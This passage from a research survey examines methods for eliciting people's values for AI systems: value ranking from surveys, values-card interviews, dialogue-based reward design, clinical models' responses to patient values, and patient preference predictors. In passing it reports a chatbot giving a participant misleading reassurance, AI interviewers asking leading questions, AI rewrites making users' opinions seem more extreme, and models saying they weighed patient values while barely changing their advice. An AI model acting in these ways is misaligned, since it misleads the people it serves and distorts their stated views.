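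The comparison exaggerates how much the written reasons help, though, because ranking values from points alone was a weak baseline. Cost-effectiveness has a 1 for all six policies, so it ranks first or joint first for every participant. The two most popular policies have a 1 for all five values, so points given to them raise every score equally and cannot affect the ranking. The table treats these two policies as the same, although one puts the municipality in charge and the other leaves things to residents. It records only whether a value passed 20 mentions, so leadership gets a 1 for both, with 349 mentions for one and 40 for the other. A table with degrees of relevance would have made the comparison fairer.

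The judges had also read the same reasons that the program used. People guessing a stranger's values will naturally rely on what the stranger wrote, so methods that also rely on it should agree with them. Nobody asked the residents whether the rankings were right, though Liscio and colleagues say that asking them would be the most effective check.

The choice of method still matters for policy. Averaged over all participants, leadership was at the bottom of the ranking based on points but at the top of the one based on written reasons. A council relying on the points ranking would conclude that residents hardly care who takes charge.

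### Asking about contradictions

The researchers hoped a system could use contradictions between participants' points and their written reasons to decide whom to question first. In their procedure, a Dutch language model labels the reasons, and the program ranks each participant's values twice, once from the points and once from the reasons. It then picks the 39 participants whose two rankings differ most, gets the correct labels for their reasons, retrains the model on those labeled reasons and repeats the process.

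This approach did not differ significantly from picking participants at random or picking the individual reasons whose predicted labels were least certain. With all three approaches, the model came close to its best performance after training on roughly 30% of the reasons.

One likely explanation is that the program mostly found people who had written very little. If someone gives one short reason, the ranking based on reasons is mostly ties and will differ from almost any ranking based on points. Large differences were also common, with an average distance of 8 between a participant's two rankings on a scale from 0 to 20. Liscio and colleagues also mention the small dataset.

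In the simulation, the program looked up labels that annotators had already assigned instead of asking residents questions. Contradictions were no better than chance as a guide to whose labels to correct, but the experiment did not test whether people would describe their values more accurately if a system showed them the contradiction. A contradiction may arise because the model got the resident's values wrong, because she connects a policy with a value in a way that few others do, or because she professes one value and acts on another. The obvious way to find out is to ask her, and chatbots can now ask such follow-up questions cheaply.

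### Reasons as rationalisations

Participants divided their points before explaining why, so their explanations could be excuses. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that moral judgments come mainly from quick intuitions, not deliberation. For example, a homeowner worried about the price of her house may write about the Frisian landscape because that sounds better.

Liscio and colleagues reply that they aim to support public participation and make it more legitimate, not to model how individuals reach moral decisions. For this reason they treat valuing as a deliberative process. This is a good answer for a council, which has to justify its policy in public. Protecting the landscape is a reason that residents are prepared to defend in public, whatever their original motive.

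The reply works less well for a system that acts for one person. An assistant that accepted the homeowner's stated reason might support moving turbines out of a nature reserve and into the field behind her house. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) also discuss Haidt's view in *Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning*, and add that moral judgments often require complex reasoning when emotions conflict. Dividing 100 points among six policies is probably closer to complex reasoning than to a snap judgment, but some of the stated reasons will still be excuses.

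A direct test would be to hide the points a participant gave one policy and see whether her reasons for the others help predict those points. If they do, the reasons contain information about her choices. The Delft studies compared their rankings only with the two judges' assessments.

### Learning value systems since 2025

Several newer projects again learn from choices, but they try to learn what each value means in a given setting as well as how people rank the values. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues start with only the names of the values. Their program uses comparisons and demonstrated behaviour to learn how far each action serves each value, and then how much weight each agent gives each value. They tested it in two simulations, one of firefighters and one of drivers choosing routes through a road network based on Shanghai's. They acknowledge that many reward functions can explain the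 same behaviour, and they assume that values are the main thing guiding their agents. Simulated drivers can be designed to meet that assumption, but a real driver may take a route because they are lost.

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) sorts travellers into groups that share the meaning of each value but weigh the values differently. The groups also reflected the purpose of the trip, such as shopping or business. Someone who pays for the fast route to a meeting and takes the cheap one to the shops may have the same values on both trips, so the method can wrongly attribute the effect of trip purpose to values. The paper leaves separating the two to future work. It also acknowledges that people in a multicultural society may not agree on what a value means. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*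 (2026) still defines a society's value system as one shared interpretation of the values, several rankings of them, and an assignment of each person to one ranking.

*Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (2026) returns to the Frisian survey. It uses the rankings from the Delft group's best method to group residents around several agreed value systems instead of a single compromise, so that the government could propose different policies in different parts of the municipality. That could suit an area whose villages want different things. But the rankings still include the penalty for values that residents leave out, so a village whose residents thought cost was too obvious to mention might get the most expensive policy.

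## Interviews by language models that draw out a person's values

A chatbot could have asked a Frisian resident why her written reasons did not mention cost. Two research groups have built systems around follow-up questions like this. In one, a chatbot interviews people about choices they have made and writes down what they pay attention to when choosing. In the other, people judge examples of a program's behaviour and discuss their judgments until a language model can predict what they would say about new examples.

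### Values cards

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) asked which values ChatGPT should follow when it answers contentious questions. Their method, Moral Graph Elicitation, combines many people's values, but it starts with individual interviews that could also be used with a single user.

One approach to these interviews takes from the philosopher Charles Taylor the idea that a value is a criterion for choosing that is not merely a means to something else. For example, someone picking a restaurant for dinner with an old friend wants a place that is open that evening and intimate enough for them to reconnect. Only the wish for intimacy reflects what the person cares about, because being open is just a practical requirement for eating there.

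A *values card* has a title, a one-line summary and a short list of things the person pays attention to when choosing by that value. The list separates values that a single word would lump together. The paper shows three cards that could all be called honesty. One person watches for doubts about her evidence, another for phrasings that the listener might misunderstand, and a third for a bodily sense of whether she means what she is saying. For the nurse with the job offer, an invented card might list "signs that my father is hiding how tired he is". From that, a system would learn that care for family means being nearby, which the label alone doesn't specify.

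GPT-4 conducts the interviews. Participants choose one of three cases in which someone might turn to ChatGPT: a Christian girl is considering an abortion, a parent has a ten-year-old who won't do his homework, or someone wants to know what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used. Participants then say what ChatGPT should consider in its answer. People usually start with a goal, a rule or a slogan, so GPT-4 asks what good thing the rule protects, when they lived by it, or whom they admire for living by it. It then asks what they, or the person they admire, paid attention to. Edelman and colleagues say the method filters out slogans such as "pro-life" and "pro-choice".

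### From a slogan to a card

Klingefjord and colleagues publish one full interview, with the participant whose opening answer on abortion their software rated the most ideological. She wrote that life is sacred to God and that an abortion would be murder. The chatbot asked for a personal experience, and she cited a commandment. When it asked again, she said that in college she had once thought she was pregnant, and would have had an abortion because she was "more concerned about myself".

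Over the next few questions, she said her faith had since matured and she had changed her mind about being pro-choice. She remembered how scared she had been and that she had not fully considered the outcome, and said she now thinks about how others would feel. She added that the Bible offers guidance for almost any situation. The chatbot asked whether consulting the Bible made her feel more confident and more aligned with her values, and she said yes to both.

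The chatbot then showed her a "Religious Adherence" card, which says that ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. The card lists feelings of loyalty and blessing, situations where those beliefs guide decisions, actions that fit the beliefs, and the consequences of not adhering to them. She agreed, as long as the user was a Christian, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. The chatbot replied that the card was specific to her and would not guide conversations with all users, but she still said no. It asked again, this time only about her own conversations with ChatGPT, and she answered "Yes but only with fellow Christians." The chatbot thanked her for submitting her value, and the transcript shows no revised card.

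The interview got past a slogan to an experience, which a rating scale could not have done. But very little of that experience is on the card. It omits her fear, her concern for other people's feelings and the condition she insisted on three times, and it includes "loyalty" and "blessing", words she never used. The chatbot's reassurance was also misleading, because the exercise was meant to work out how ChatGPT should answer everybody.

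One possible reason for the generic wording is that participants do not always see a card written for them. The system drafts a card, then checks whether an earlier participant's card is similar enough and, if so, shows that one instead. When asked afterwards, 95% of participants said the merged card represented them well. That may mean the merging works, or that people readily approve a card written for somebody else.

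### Judging which value is wiser

After the interview, participants compare cards that other people produced. The paper defines one value as wiser than another in a given context if someone who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the other there. The wiser value might express more clearly what mattered about the other, or balance it against a further concern.

This is hard to judge in the abstract, so GPT-4 writes a short story about a fictional person who moves from one value to the other. In one story about the homework question, the person starts out wanting to instil discipline. They then realise that they had been after a sense of achievement all along, and conclude that curiosity is a better route to it. Each participant reads three stories and says whether the person in each became wiser.

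Where a majority agree, the software draws an arrow from the less wise card to the wiser one, producing the *moral graph*. PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages, then orders the cards, so that a card gains most from being judged wiser than cards that were themselves judged wiser than others. On the abortion question, women who said they had had or considered an abortion most often produced a card called "Informed Autonomy". It rose in the ranking as more people's judgments came in, though it slipped slightly in a simple count of votes. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign the method can find expertise without anyone appointing experts, though the result concerns only one card on one question.

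The stories are a weak point, because the researchers instructed GPT-4 to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. They acknowledge not knowing how far a convincing story can sway people. One check would be to give half the participants a story in which the same person makes the opposite change.

### The trial with 500 Americans

The trial involved 500 people, representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant took 15 minutes, and 97% ended up with a card. The resulting graph had 85 cards and 100 arrows.

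Most participants (89.1%) felt well represented. The researchers showed people their own card next to one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and 89% thought theirs was placed fairly. An appendix instead describes the 89% as endorsing the wiser card over their own, which would be a much bigger concession. About three quarters said they had gained respect for the other participants. People whose opening answers were ideological felt as well represented as everyone else.

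The researchers ran two comparison studies, each with 300 people, on Polis, a website where participants submit short statements and vote on each other's. Moral Graph Elicitation scored higher on every relevant survey question.

These ratings are impressive for a process that dealt partly with abortion, but they measure only how participants felt about the process. Patients in the lung cancer study also felt clear about their values, whether or not they had done an exercise. The trial did not test whether a card predicts what its author would choose, and the researchers did not yet know whether people would prefer a model trained on the graph.

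When participants picked the cards that would be wise to apply to their question, they chose cards written for the other questions about as often as cards written for their own (38.3% and 38.2% of the time). Klingefjord and colleagues conclude that the cards carry over to new situations, but the cards might also be too general to be very informative about any particular situation, as "Religious Adherence" seems to be.

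A reader commenting on *New paper on aligning AI with human values*, a forum post announcing the work, points out that the cards' format determines how much people spell out and how much they leave to the language model's common sense. A card with four general lines leaves a lot to the model.

### Teaching a program what "respect" means

Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment, a system from the University of Waterloo in Canada, keeps its whole conversation with a person and uses that as the standard, without ever writing a summary of the person's values. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024) explains the system with a simple computer game. Four characters each own an orchard on a small grid, and the main character, controlled by a program, earns points for picking apples but none for collecting rubbish. The user types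 that this character should act respectfully, and the system then has to find out what she means.

The system starts with more than a thousand recordings of the character's behaviour, groups similar ones and shows the user the most typical recording from each group. She says whether the character acted respectfully and explains why in one to three sentences. A language model then guesses what she bases her judgments on, for instance whether the character stays in its own orchard. It also suggests other things she could consider, such as whether the character picks up rubbish or steals apples. She says whether the guess is right and whether the suggestions matter to her, and she can go back and explain the first recordings again.

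Next, the language model judges a fresh set of recordings as it expects her to, and the system asks her about the one where it is least certain. It measures the uncertainty of a recording $\tau$ as

$$U(\tau) = 1 - |p_1(\tau) - p_0(\tau)|$$

where $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the probabilities that the model assigns to "respectful" and "disrespectful". If these are 0.95 and 0.05, the uncertainty is 0.1. If they are 0.55 and 0.45, it is 0.9, and the system asks about that recording. Her answer joins the rest of the conversation.

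To score new behaviour, the language model takes the conversation and a text version of the new recording, and predicts whether the person interviewed would call the behaviour respectful. Another program could then learn how to behave from these scores, but the researchers tested only the scoring.

### Two studies with 30 participants

*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) reports two studies. In the first, 21 people taught the system what they meant by respect in the orchard game. In the second, nine people taught it how a self-driving car with failed brakes should choose whom to hit. After the conversation, each person labelled 50 more examples, and the researchers used 20 of these to test each method.

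| Method | Examples from each person | Respect | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full dialogue | 4 (respect) or 6 (car) | 68% | 65% |
| Language model without the reflective part | 4 or 6 | 59% | 53% |
| Neural network trained on one person | 30 | 59% | 79% |
| Neural network trained on everyone | 30 | 48% | 77% |

The figures for respect are averages of the accuracy on respectful and on disrespectful examples, so guessing would score 50%.

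Participants meant very different things by "respect". They used 12 criteria in total, and only two participants used the same set. One person cared only about whether the character stayed in its own orchard, while others used up to seven criteria. Some criteria depended on the order of events, such as whether the character picked up rubbish before eating an apple, or entered an orchard only after its owner had entered theirs. These differences probably explain why the network trained on everyone's answers did no better than guessing.

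People agreed more about the car, and the conventional networks clearly did better there. They needed five times as many examples, but at the participants' pace, 30 labels would have taken about seven minutes, whereas the average conversation took over 18. The networks in the table also had the advantage of receiving each dilemma as a list of features. When given pictures instead, the individual networks scored only 67%. Conversation seems most worthwhile when people use the same word for different things and nobody knows in advance which features to record.

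The advantage over the version without reflection was 9 percentage points for respect and 12 for the car, though with only nine people the second figure could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 27. According to the 2024 version of the paper, the simpler method used only what participants wrote before the system made its suggestions. Participants labelled the test examples after the whole conversation. If a suggestion changed what someone meant by respect, the full dialogue would include the new definition and the simpler method would still use the old one, so the full dialogue would score better on the test. The gain therefore doesn't show whether the conversation brought out a view or created one.

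### Leading questions and newer interviewers

In interviews afterwards, several participants said that the system's suggestions had led them to revise or narrow their definitions of respect, or to think of it in ways they had not considered. At least one kept their original view. Blair and colleagues regard these changes as a benefit of reflection, and sometimes they surely are. A person who had not thought about stolen apples may recognise at once that they matter to her, but another may adopt the idea only because the system suggested it.

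*SparkMe* (2026), which describes a newer AI interviewer, defines a question as leading if it introduces new content, contains a presupposition or evaluates the person's answer. By that definition, the Waterloo system is designed to ask leading questions. GPT-4 also asked one when it asked the Christian participant whether reading the Bible made her more "confident", a word she had not yet used.

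Banning all such questions would also prevent useful reminders. Researchers could instead test how much the suggestions matter by giving different people different ones, or by asking the same people again a week later without any, but neither group did this.

The language models in these studies are now old. Klingefjord and colleagues used GPT-4. The 2025 Waterloo paper names GPT-3.5, while the earlier version says GPT-4 Turbo wrote the suggestions. Research on AI interviewers has since grown quickly, but most of it covers ordinary surveys and research interviews.

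*Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI interviewers that speak aloud, found that they can clarify a question and ask again when an answer is ambiguous, but that the quality of their follow-up questions is unclear. Values interviews depend heavily on follow-up questions. *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (2025) says that survey researchers lack systematic knowledge of how well such interviews work for opinions as opposed to facts.

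In a pilot study, *AInterviewer* (2026) compared its software with trained human interviewers in interviews with university students about seeking help. The software collected more text in total because it formulated questions much faster. The human interviewers got slightly more specific answers (3.8 against 3.5), but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

*When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026) points out that researchers have judged automated interviewers largely by their output, such as how informative the answers are. This is not enough for interviews about values, because a long, specific answer can still repeat what the interviewer suggested.

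### Passing remarks and silences

A system can also misjudge someone's values without leading her, because of which topics happened to come up. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people chat casually for about a month with a bot that was built on Claude Sonnet 4 and had no instructions to ask about values. A language model then used each person's chats to fill in Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire for them. On average, its answers matched theirs exactly 30.1% of the time and came within one point on the six-point scale 63.6% of the time.

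One participant remarked that if she kept talking about her job, the bot's impression of her would come only from her job. Topics that never came up also caused errors. One man had rated the security of his country 5 out of 6, but the model gave it a 2 because the conversation had not covered it.

When the man read the model's explanation, he began to doubt his own rating and said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." He may have learned something about himself, but Yun and colleagues consider his reaction an example of people trusting a fluent explanation too much.

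Participants also compared the two value profiles without knowing which was which, and 75% preferred the one based on their own survey answers. The other 25% had some good reasons, such as one woman who realised she had misread several of the survey questions. The study covers casual conversation. A proper interview should do better because the interviewer can ask about subjects that haven't come up, but the interviewer still has to distinguish people who have never thought about a subject from people who don't care about it.

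### Whether approval catches mistakes

Moral Graph Elicitation guards against wrong cards mainly by showing people their card and letting them have it changed. Nobody has tested how many wrong cards this catches, but two experiments on related tasks are discouraging.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose the better of two chatbot answers and then explain their choice. On some trials, the page showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had picked. They missed 91% of these swaps, and many wrote reasons for preferring the answer they had rejected. People would probably notice more swaps if the choices involved their values, since few have strong feelings about a chatbot's answer to a trivia question. In earlier experiments on moral and political attitudes, which Wu cites, people noticed between a third and a half of the swaps, which is still too few to rely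 on people to catch such errors.

Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, studied a situation closer to that of someone reading her own card. They asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs about their political opinions. An AI model then wrote its own version of each opinion, which the participants could edit until it was right. They changed only 23% of these versions, mostly in minor ways, and preferred the AI's paragraph to their own 63% of the time. About half of those who preferred it said it reflected their opinion better. Yet other people who read both paragraphs thought the writer seemed more extreme and more confident in the AI version, and most writers had said they did not want to seem more extreme.

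The researchers warned people that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme, but this did not lead them to edit more. Telling the model to preserve the writer's position did not significantly reduce the distortion. Selecting outputs with a model trained on readers' ratings did reduce it, but people liked the resulting text less. The distortion was roughly half as large when the AI started from the person's full paragraph instead of a rating alone or a few bullet points. This suggests that a values card should keep as much of the person's own wording as possible.

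Given these results, the fact that 89.1% of participants felt represented is only weak evidence that their cards were accurate. A stricter check would be to mix a participant's card with several similar ones and see whether she can pick it out. Another would be to have a model predict from the card how she would answer new questions, then show her the predictions. The second check would probably have exposed the problem with "Religious Adherence", because a model following that card would have predicted that the card's author wanted ChatGPT to encourage a Muslim user's faith.

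## Clinical language models told a patient's values

An accurate record of someone's values is of little use if the system that reads it gives the same advice regardless. Medicine is a good place to test this because patients often state what matters to them, and the right treatment can depend on it. In an experiment published in March 2026, researchers added one-sentence statements of a patient's values to medical cases and measured how much the advice of four language models changed.

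### Two cases and 12 statements

The two cases, one heart and one cancer, came from the records of patients on Medicaid, the US public health insurance program for people with low incomes. Each model received each case 13 times, once with a note that the patient had stated no preferences and once with each of the 12 statements.

The statements formed six opposing pairs. In one pair, the patient either cared more about quality of life than about its length, or wanted to live as long as possible despite side effects. The other pairs concerned risk, cost, natural remedies, the burden of treatment, and whether the patient wanted to hear every option or be told what to do.

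Along with each recommendation, the model had to rate how aggressive it was, from 1 (most conservative) to 5. The researchers derived three measures from these ratings. A model's *default value orientation* is its average rating when the patient has stated no preferences. Its *value sensitivity* to a statement $c$ is

$$S_c = \frac{|A_c - A_0|}{4}$$

where $A_c$ is the rating with the statement, $A_0$ is the rating without it, and 4 is the distance between the ends of the scale. A move from 3 to 2 gives a sensitivity of 0.25, and so does a move from 3 to 4. Because this measure ignores direction, a third one, *directional concordance*, gives the share of statements that moved the rating the expected way. It covers only eight of the 12 statements. A patient who wants a simple treatment plan, for instance, does not necessarily want a less aggressive one.

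| Model | Default rating | Average shift, in points | Statements with the expected shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 6 of 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.5 | 5 of 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 8 of 8 |

Whenever a patient had stated a value, the models reported that they had considered it, but their ratings moved by only 0.5 to 1.1 points on average. The paper describes this as 3% to 7% of the maximum shift, but its sensitivity figures come to about 13% to 27%. In six of the seven cases where a model's rating did not move in the expected direction, it did not move at all. For example, Gemini gave the same ratings for a patient who put quality of life before length of life as for one who had stated no values.

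The averages somewhat understate how responsive the models were. They include the four statements with no expected direction, and without those the shifts range from about 0.7 to 1.2 points. The ends of the scale also limit how far ratings can shift. Claude and Gemini started at 2, so their ratings could rise by three points but fall by only one. Both moved by two points when the patient wanted to live as long as possible or was willing to take risks, and by at most half a point when the patient wanted the opposite. GPT-5.2 started higher and moved more for the cautious patients.

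Claude may therefore give a cautious patient suitable advice without responding to her values. A patient who wants every possible treatment but doesn't think to say so would get the same cautious advice.

It is also unclear how far the ratings should have moved. If one treatment is much better for a heart condition, a good doctor might recommend it to nearly every patient, whatever they say about cost. The researchers specified which way each statement should move the ratings, but not by how much. They plan to have clinicians judge the answers in a larger study with 20 to 30 cases.

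The most obvious limitation is the small scale, since each model answered each version of only two cases once. The models also scored themselves, so a model could change its treatment advice without changing its score, or the reverse. Each model used a true-or-false field to report whether it had considered the patient's values, but the prompt had already told it to integrate those values into its reasoning. All four models have since been superseded, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems, though the method would work just as well on them.

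### Listing values and applying them

The researchers then tried six ways of making GPT-5.2 more responsive, using only the heart case. One prompt told it to list the patient's values before recommending anything and to explain how each affected the decision. This did not help. The average shift fell from 0.67 to 0.58 points, and the number of statements with the expected shift stayed at four out of eight.

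The likely reason is that GPT-5.2 had already acknowledged the values every time, so the prompt mostly had it repeat a step that worked. The next step, working out which treatment a value favours and by how much, seems to have been missing.

Another prompt required that step by having the model score the options against the patient's values in a decision matrix, like the weighted sum in a decision aid. The average shift rose to 0.92 points, and five of the eight statements had the expected effect. Results were equally good with a prompt that had the model first rate its default tendencies and then describe how the patient's values changed them.

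One extra statement out of eight could easily be chance, and none of the prompts produced a statistically significant change. But the test was poorly suited to the question because it measured the overall change in how aggressive the recommendations were. A successful prompt would make them more aggressive for some patients and less so for others, and these changes would largely cancel out. So the decision matrix remains a promising idea that nobody has properly tested. It also lets a doctor see which score is wrong and correct it.

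### Defaults in harder cases

*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that models respond to values, because it examines what models chose instead of how they rated themselves. The researchers wrote 50 dilemmas, such as whether to hold a psychiatric patient against his will, each with two medically reasonable options. Each option served some of four values at the expense of others: autonomy, acting in the patient's interest, avoiding harm, and justice. Twelve models answered every dilemma ten times, and 25 American physicians answered each one once.

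In three of the models, the team also tested how changes to the text affected the decision. Running the same case again changed 3% of decisions, and rewording the sentences about values changed fewer than 9%. Reversing the meaning of those sentences changed 23%. The models were therefore responding to the content, though more than three quarters of their decisions stayed the same after the reversal. Some of those decisions should have stayed the same, since a case contains other considerations too.

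The models' explanations were more balanced than their decisions. They mentioned 86% of the values at stake on average, counting both sides of each dilemma equally. But the typical model made the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 82% of the dilemmas, and it was no less consistent where the physicians disagreed. In 24 of the 50 dilemmas, neither option got more than 70% of the physicians' votes.

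When doctors differ on a question, someone who asks two of them may hear both sides, but everyone who consults the same model gets the same answer. This consistency is a drawback here, though it is normally a virtue in a medical tool.

Chandak and colleagues also estimated how much weight each model gave the four values, using a formula like the one used for choices between kidney patients. Eight of the 12 models fell within the range of the individual physicians. The other four, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4, gave autonomy between 6% and 13% of the total weight, compared with 44% for the physicians as a group. These estimates are fairly rough, since only six of the 12 models kept the same top value when other physicians reclassified which values each option served.

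### Labels for a model's values

If models differ in their defaults, doctors and patients should probably know before they use one. The University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?* announced a proposal by Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School and others for labels that show these defaults. The proposal, called Values In the Model, would test each clinical system on a large library of cases in which values conflict and publish the results with the system.

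*Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels* illustrates the problem through the case of a 60-year-old man with back pain. A system tuned for a hospital that charges per procedure recommends a scan, and one tuned for an insurer recommends waiting and physiotherapy. Both answers are medically defensible, so the man cannot tell from the advice that financial interests influenced it. A label could state that a system leans towards intervention, or that developers deliberately trained it to recommend more procedures. It could also show that the system's advice usually matches the majority view among insurers and conflicts with the majority view among patients.

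The proposal depends on an independent and regularly updated set of cases, because developers may otherwise train their models on the test. A single overall score would also hide differences between cases. In the Medicaid experiment, GPT-5.2's default rating was 4 for the heart case and 3 for the cancer case.

More seriously, a label about defaults does not show whether the system will change its advice once a patient says what she wants. A system with unusual defaults that adapts readily may suit her better than one with average defaults that hardly changes its advice. Sensitivity and directional concordance would therefore be useful additions, provided that clinicians rather than the models score the recommendations.

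### Predicting what a patient would have wanted

A patient in a coma cannot tell a system what she values, so a relative or other *surrogate* usually decides for her and is supposed to choose as she would have chosen. To test how well surrogates do this, researchers ask people how they would want to be treated in imagined illnesses, then ask their surrogates to predict the answers. Surrogates are right about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing on a yes-or-no question.

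People can also write down their wishes in advance, but decades of campaigns have persuaded relatively few to do so. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) cites a review that found no evidence that such planning affects end-of-life decisions or makes care more likely to match patients' goals.

The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a *patient preference predictor*, a program that would estimate a patient's wishes from surveys of people with similar characteristics, such as age. Critics objected that statistics about other people leave out the patient's own reasons. Brian Earp and his co-authors responded in 2024 with *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, which suggested training a language model on material such as the patient's own emails, medical records,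 questionnaires or recorded interviews. Doctors and relatives could then ask the model what the patient would probably have wanted.

Predictions so far have been about as accurate as those of human surrogates. Earp and colleagues report that one prototype, which used somewhat different machine-learning methods, reached up to 70.6% accuracy. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng found that GPT-4 predicted about 70% of the choices of simulated patients. In one experiment, its accuracy rose from 53% with five sample answers to 64% with ten, then levelled off. The studies used different questions and people, so a lead of two or three percentage points over surrogates means little.

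Earp and his co-authors hope for about 85% accuracy, based on a study that used long interviews to simulate 1,052 people. But that 85% is relative to how consistently people repeat their own answers. If people gave the same answer two weeks later 80% of the time, a simulation at 85% of that level would match them 68% of the time, which is no better than surrogates do on medical questions.

The same paper mentions evidence that basic demographic data may be enough to match surrogates' accuracy. If so, a program can reach roughly 70% accuracy without any information about the patient's own values. A personalised predictor should therefore have to beat one that uses only demographic data, especially for patients who want something unusual for their age and background, since they have the most to lose from a prediction based on group averages.

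### Training a proxy on practice dilemmas

According to NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, a team at the National University of Singapore is building a newer version of the idea that learns from people's responses to practice scenarios instead of their old emails. The system is meant to record how priorities such as comfort and independence shift with the circumstances, and to show which values lie behind each recommendation. The project's page reports 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype.

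That figure comes from *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025). Fifteen people aged 41 to 68 first chose the daily activities and goals of care that mattered to them and rated how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then read five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of an illness with the family in disagreement, and decided each time whether they would want to be resuscitated if their heart stopped. After each decision, they saw what the agent, built on GPT-4o, had decided for them and why. They could correct its reasoning and revise their own preferences before the next scenario.

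Participants said they agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 decisions (86.7%). In nine of those 65, the agent had chosen the opposite of what they had just chosen, and they accepted its answer after reading its reasons. The agent matched their original choice in only 56 decisions (75%).

Even a 75% match is weak evidence that the agent had learned what these 15 people valued. The paper lists every decision, and a rule that gave everyone the most common answer to each scenario would have matched 53 of the 75, only three fewer than the agent. The comparison slightly favours the rule, because one has to know the answers to find the most common one.

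Nine of the 15 participants changed at least one of their stated preferences during the rehearsal. The agent may have reminded them of something important, and one purpose of a rehearsal is to let people reconsider. But the agent may also have persuaded them, as the suggestions in the orchard game may have done, and a patient who is unconscious by the time anyone acts on the result cannot change her mind back.

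The study is more informative about what people want from such a proxy. Six of the 15 could not name anyone they would trust to decide for them. Sim and colleagues sorted the participants' ideas into four roles:

| Role | What the agent would do |
|---|---|
| Decision support | Ask questions that help the person work out her priorities |
| Educational tool | Let people practise difficult decisions before they face them |
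| Legal proxy | Uphold the person's earlier wishes if relatives disagree or she cannot speak |
| Proxy with human sign-off | Argue for her wishes, with a person making the final decision |

Participants often moved between these roles as they thought about trust, family conflict and safeguards. The researchers favour an advocate that gets to know someone over the years and speaks for her when others discuss her care. When participants rejected the agent's decision, they said it had overlooked things like their family's feelings, the cost, or a realistic chance of recovery. A system could ask about all of these in advance.

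### Whether a prediction can replace consent

Some critics argue that even a perfectly accurate prediction would not respect a patient's autonomy. When a woman refuses a ventilator, her refusal matters partly because she herself decided which of her wishes to stand by, and a program that predicts the refusal leaves out that decision.

This seems right, but a daughter's guess about her father is not his consent either, and surrogates guess wrong about a third of the time. The better argument for letting the daughter decide is that her father may have appointed her, knowing she would face situations he had not foreseen. A predictor could have similar authority only if he had chosen it too. Earp and his co-authors hold a similar view. They would use the predictor by default if the patient is known to have wanted it, and otherwise leave the choice to the family.

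A predictor can help a family find a relevant sentence in a patient's writing, which can otherwise be hard. In an example that Earp's team quotes, a program points to a 1990 email in which a man wrote that he would never want to be kept alive in the state his friend's father was in after a stroke. His relatives can read the email and judge whether it still applies. This use avoids most of the problem of consent, because the evidence is the patient's own words and a person makes the decision. It also answers the first half of another objection, that a predictor is unnecessary if the patient wrote down his wishes and unhelpful if he didn't, because its prediction would then have to rest on unrelated material.

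The second half of the objection is harder to answer. Without such an email, the relatives would get a probability they cannot check, when they may badly want someone else to decide. Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* warns that an accurate predictor might morally or even legally oblige surrogates and doctors to follow it, which would stop them from doing what they think is best for the patient. Earp and his co-authors reply that the tool would be optional and that people would remain responsible. One of their reviewers doubted that this would remove the pressure to follow it, and Earp and his co-authors agree that small trials should measure that pressure first.

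Earp's team wants the program to identify the treatment that fits a patient's deeper values, even if she would have chosen differently. For example, terror of needles might have made her refuse an injection that she otherwise had every reason to want. Looking past the phobia is sensible in that case, but the same reasoning could be used to defend a program that overruled a considered refusal. The usual accuracy test compares predictions with what people say they would choose, so it would give a lower score to a program that correctly looked past the phobia. Any prediction that departs from what the patient would probably have said should therefore come with an explanation, so that the people who knew her can object.

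Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, suggest also using predictions of a patient's preferences to improve decisions about her best interests. Her likely wishes would then be evidence about what is good for her, and nobody would have to treat them as her decision.

Earp and his co-authors mention a simpler proposal for people who can still decide, in which the predictor fills in an advance directive and the person then edits and approves it. Her approval would make the directive a statement of her own wishes, and editing a draft would take less effort than starting from a blank form. The risk is that people tend to accept what an AI has written about them, as they did when a model rewrote their political opinions. She could test the directive on new scenarios before approving it, as with a values card.

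## Battlefield triage systems set to a person's decision attributes

An army medic who reaches several casualties at once has to choose whom to treat first, and experienced medics often disagree about the order. In 2022, the US military's research agency DARPA announced In the Moment, a programme to test whether people will delegate such choices to an AI system that decides as they would. The system applies the values of the person who delegates the choice, even though the casualties bear the consequences.

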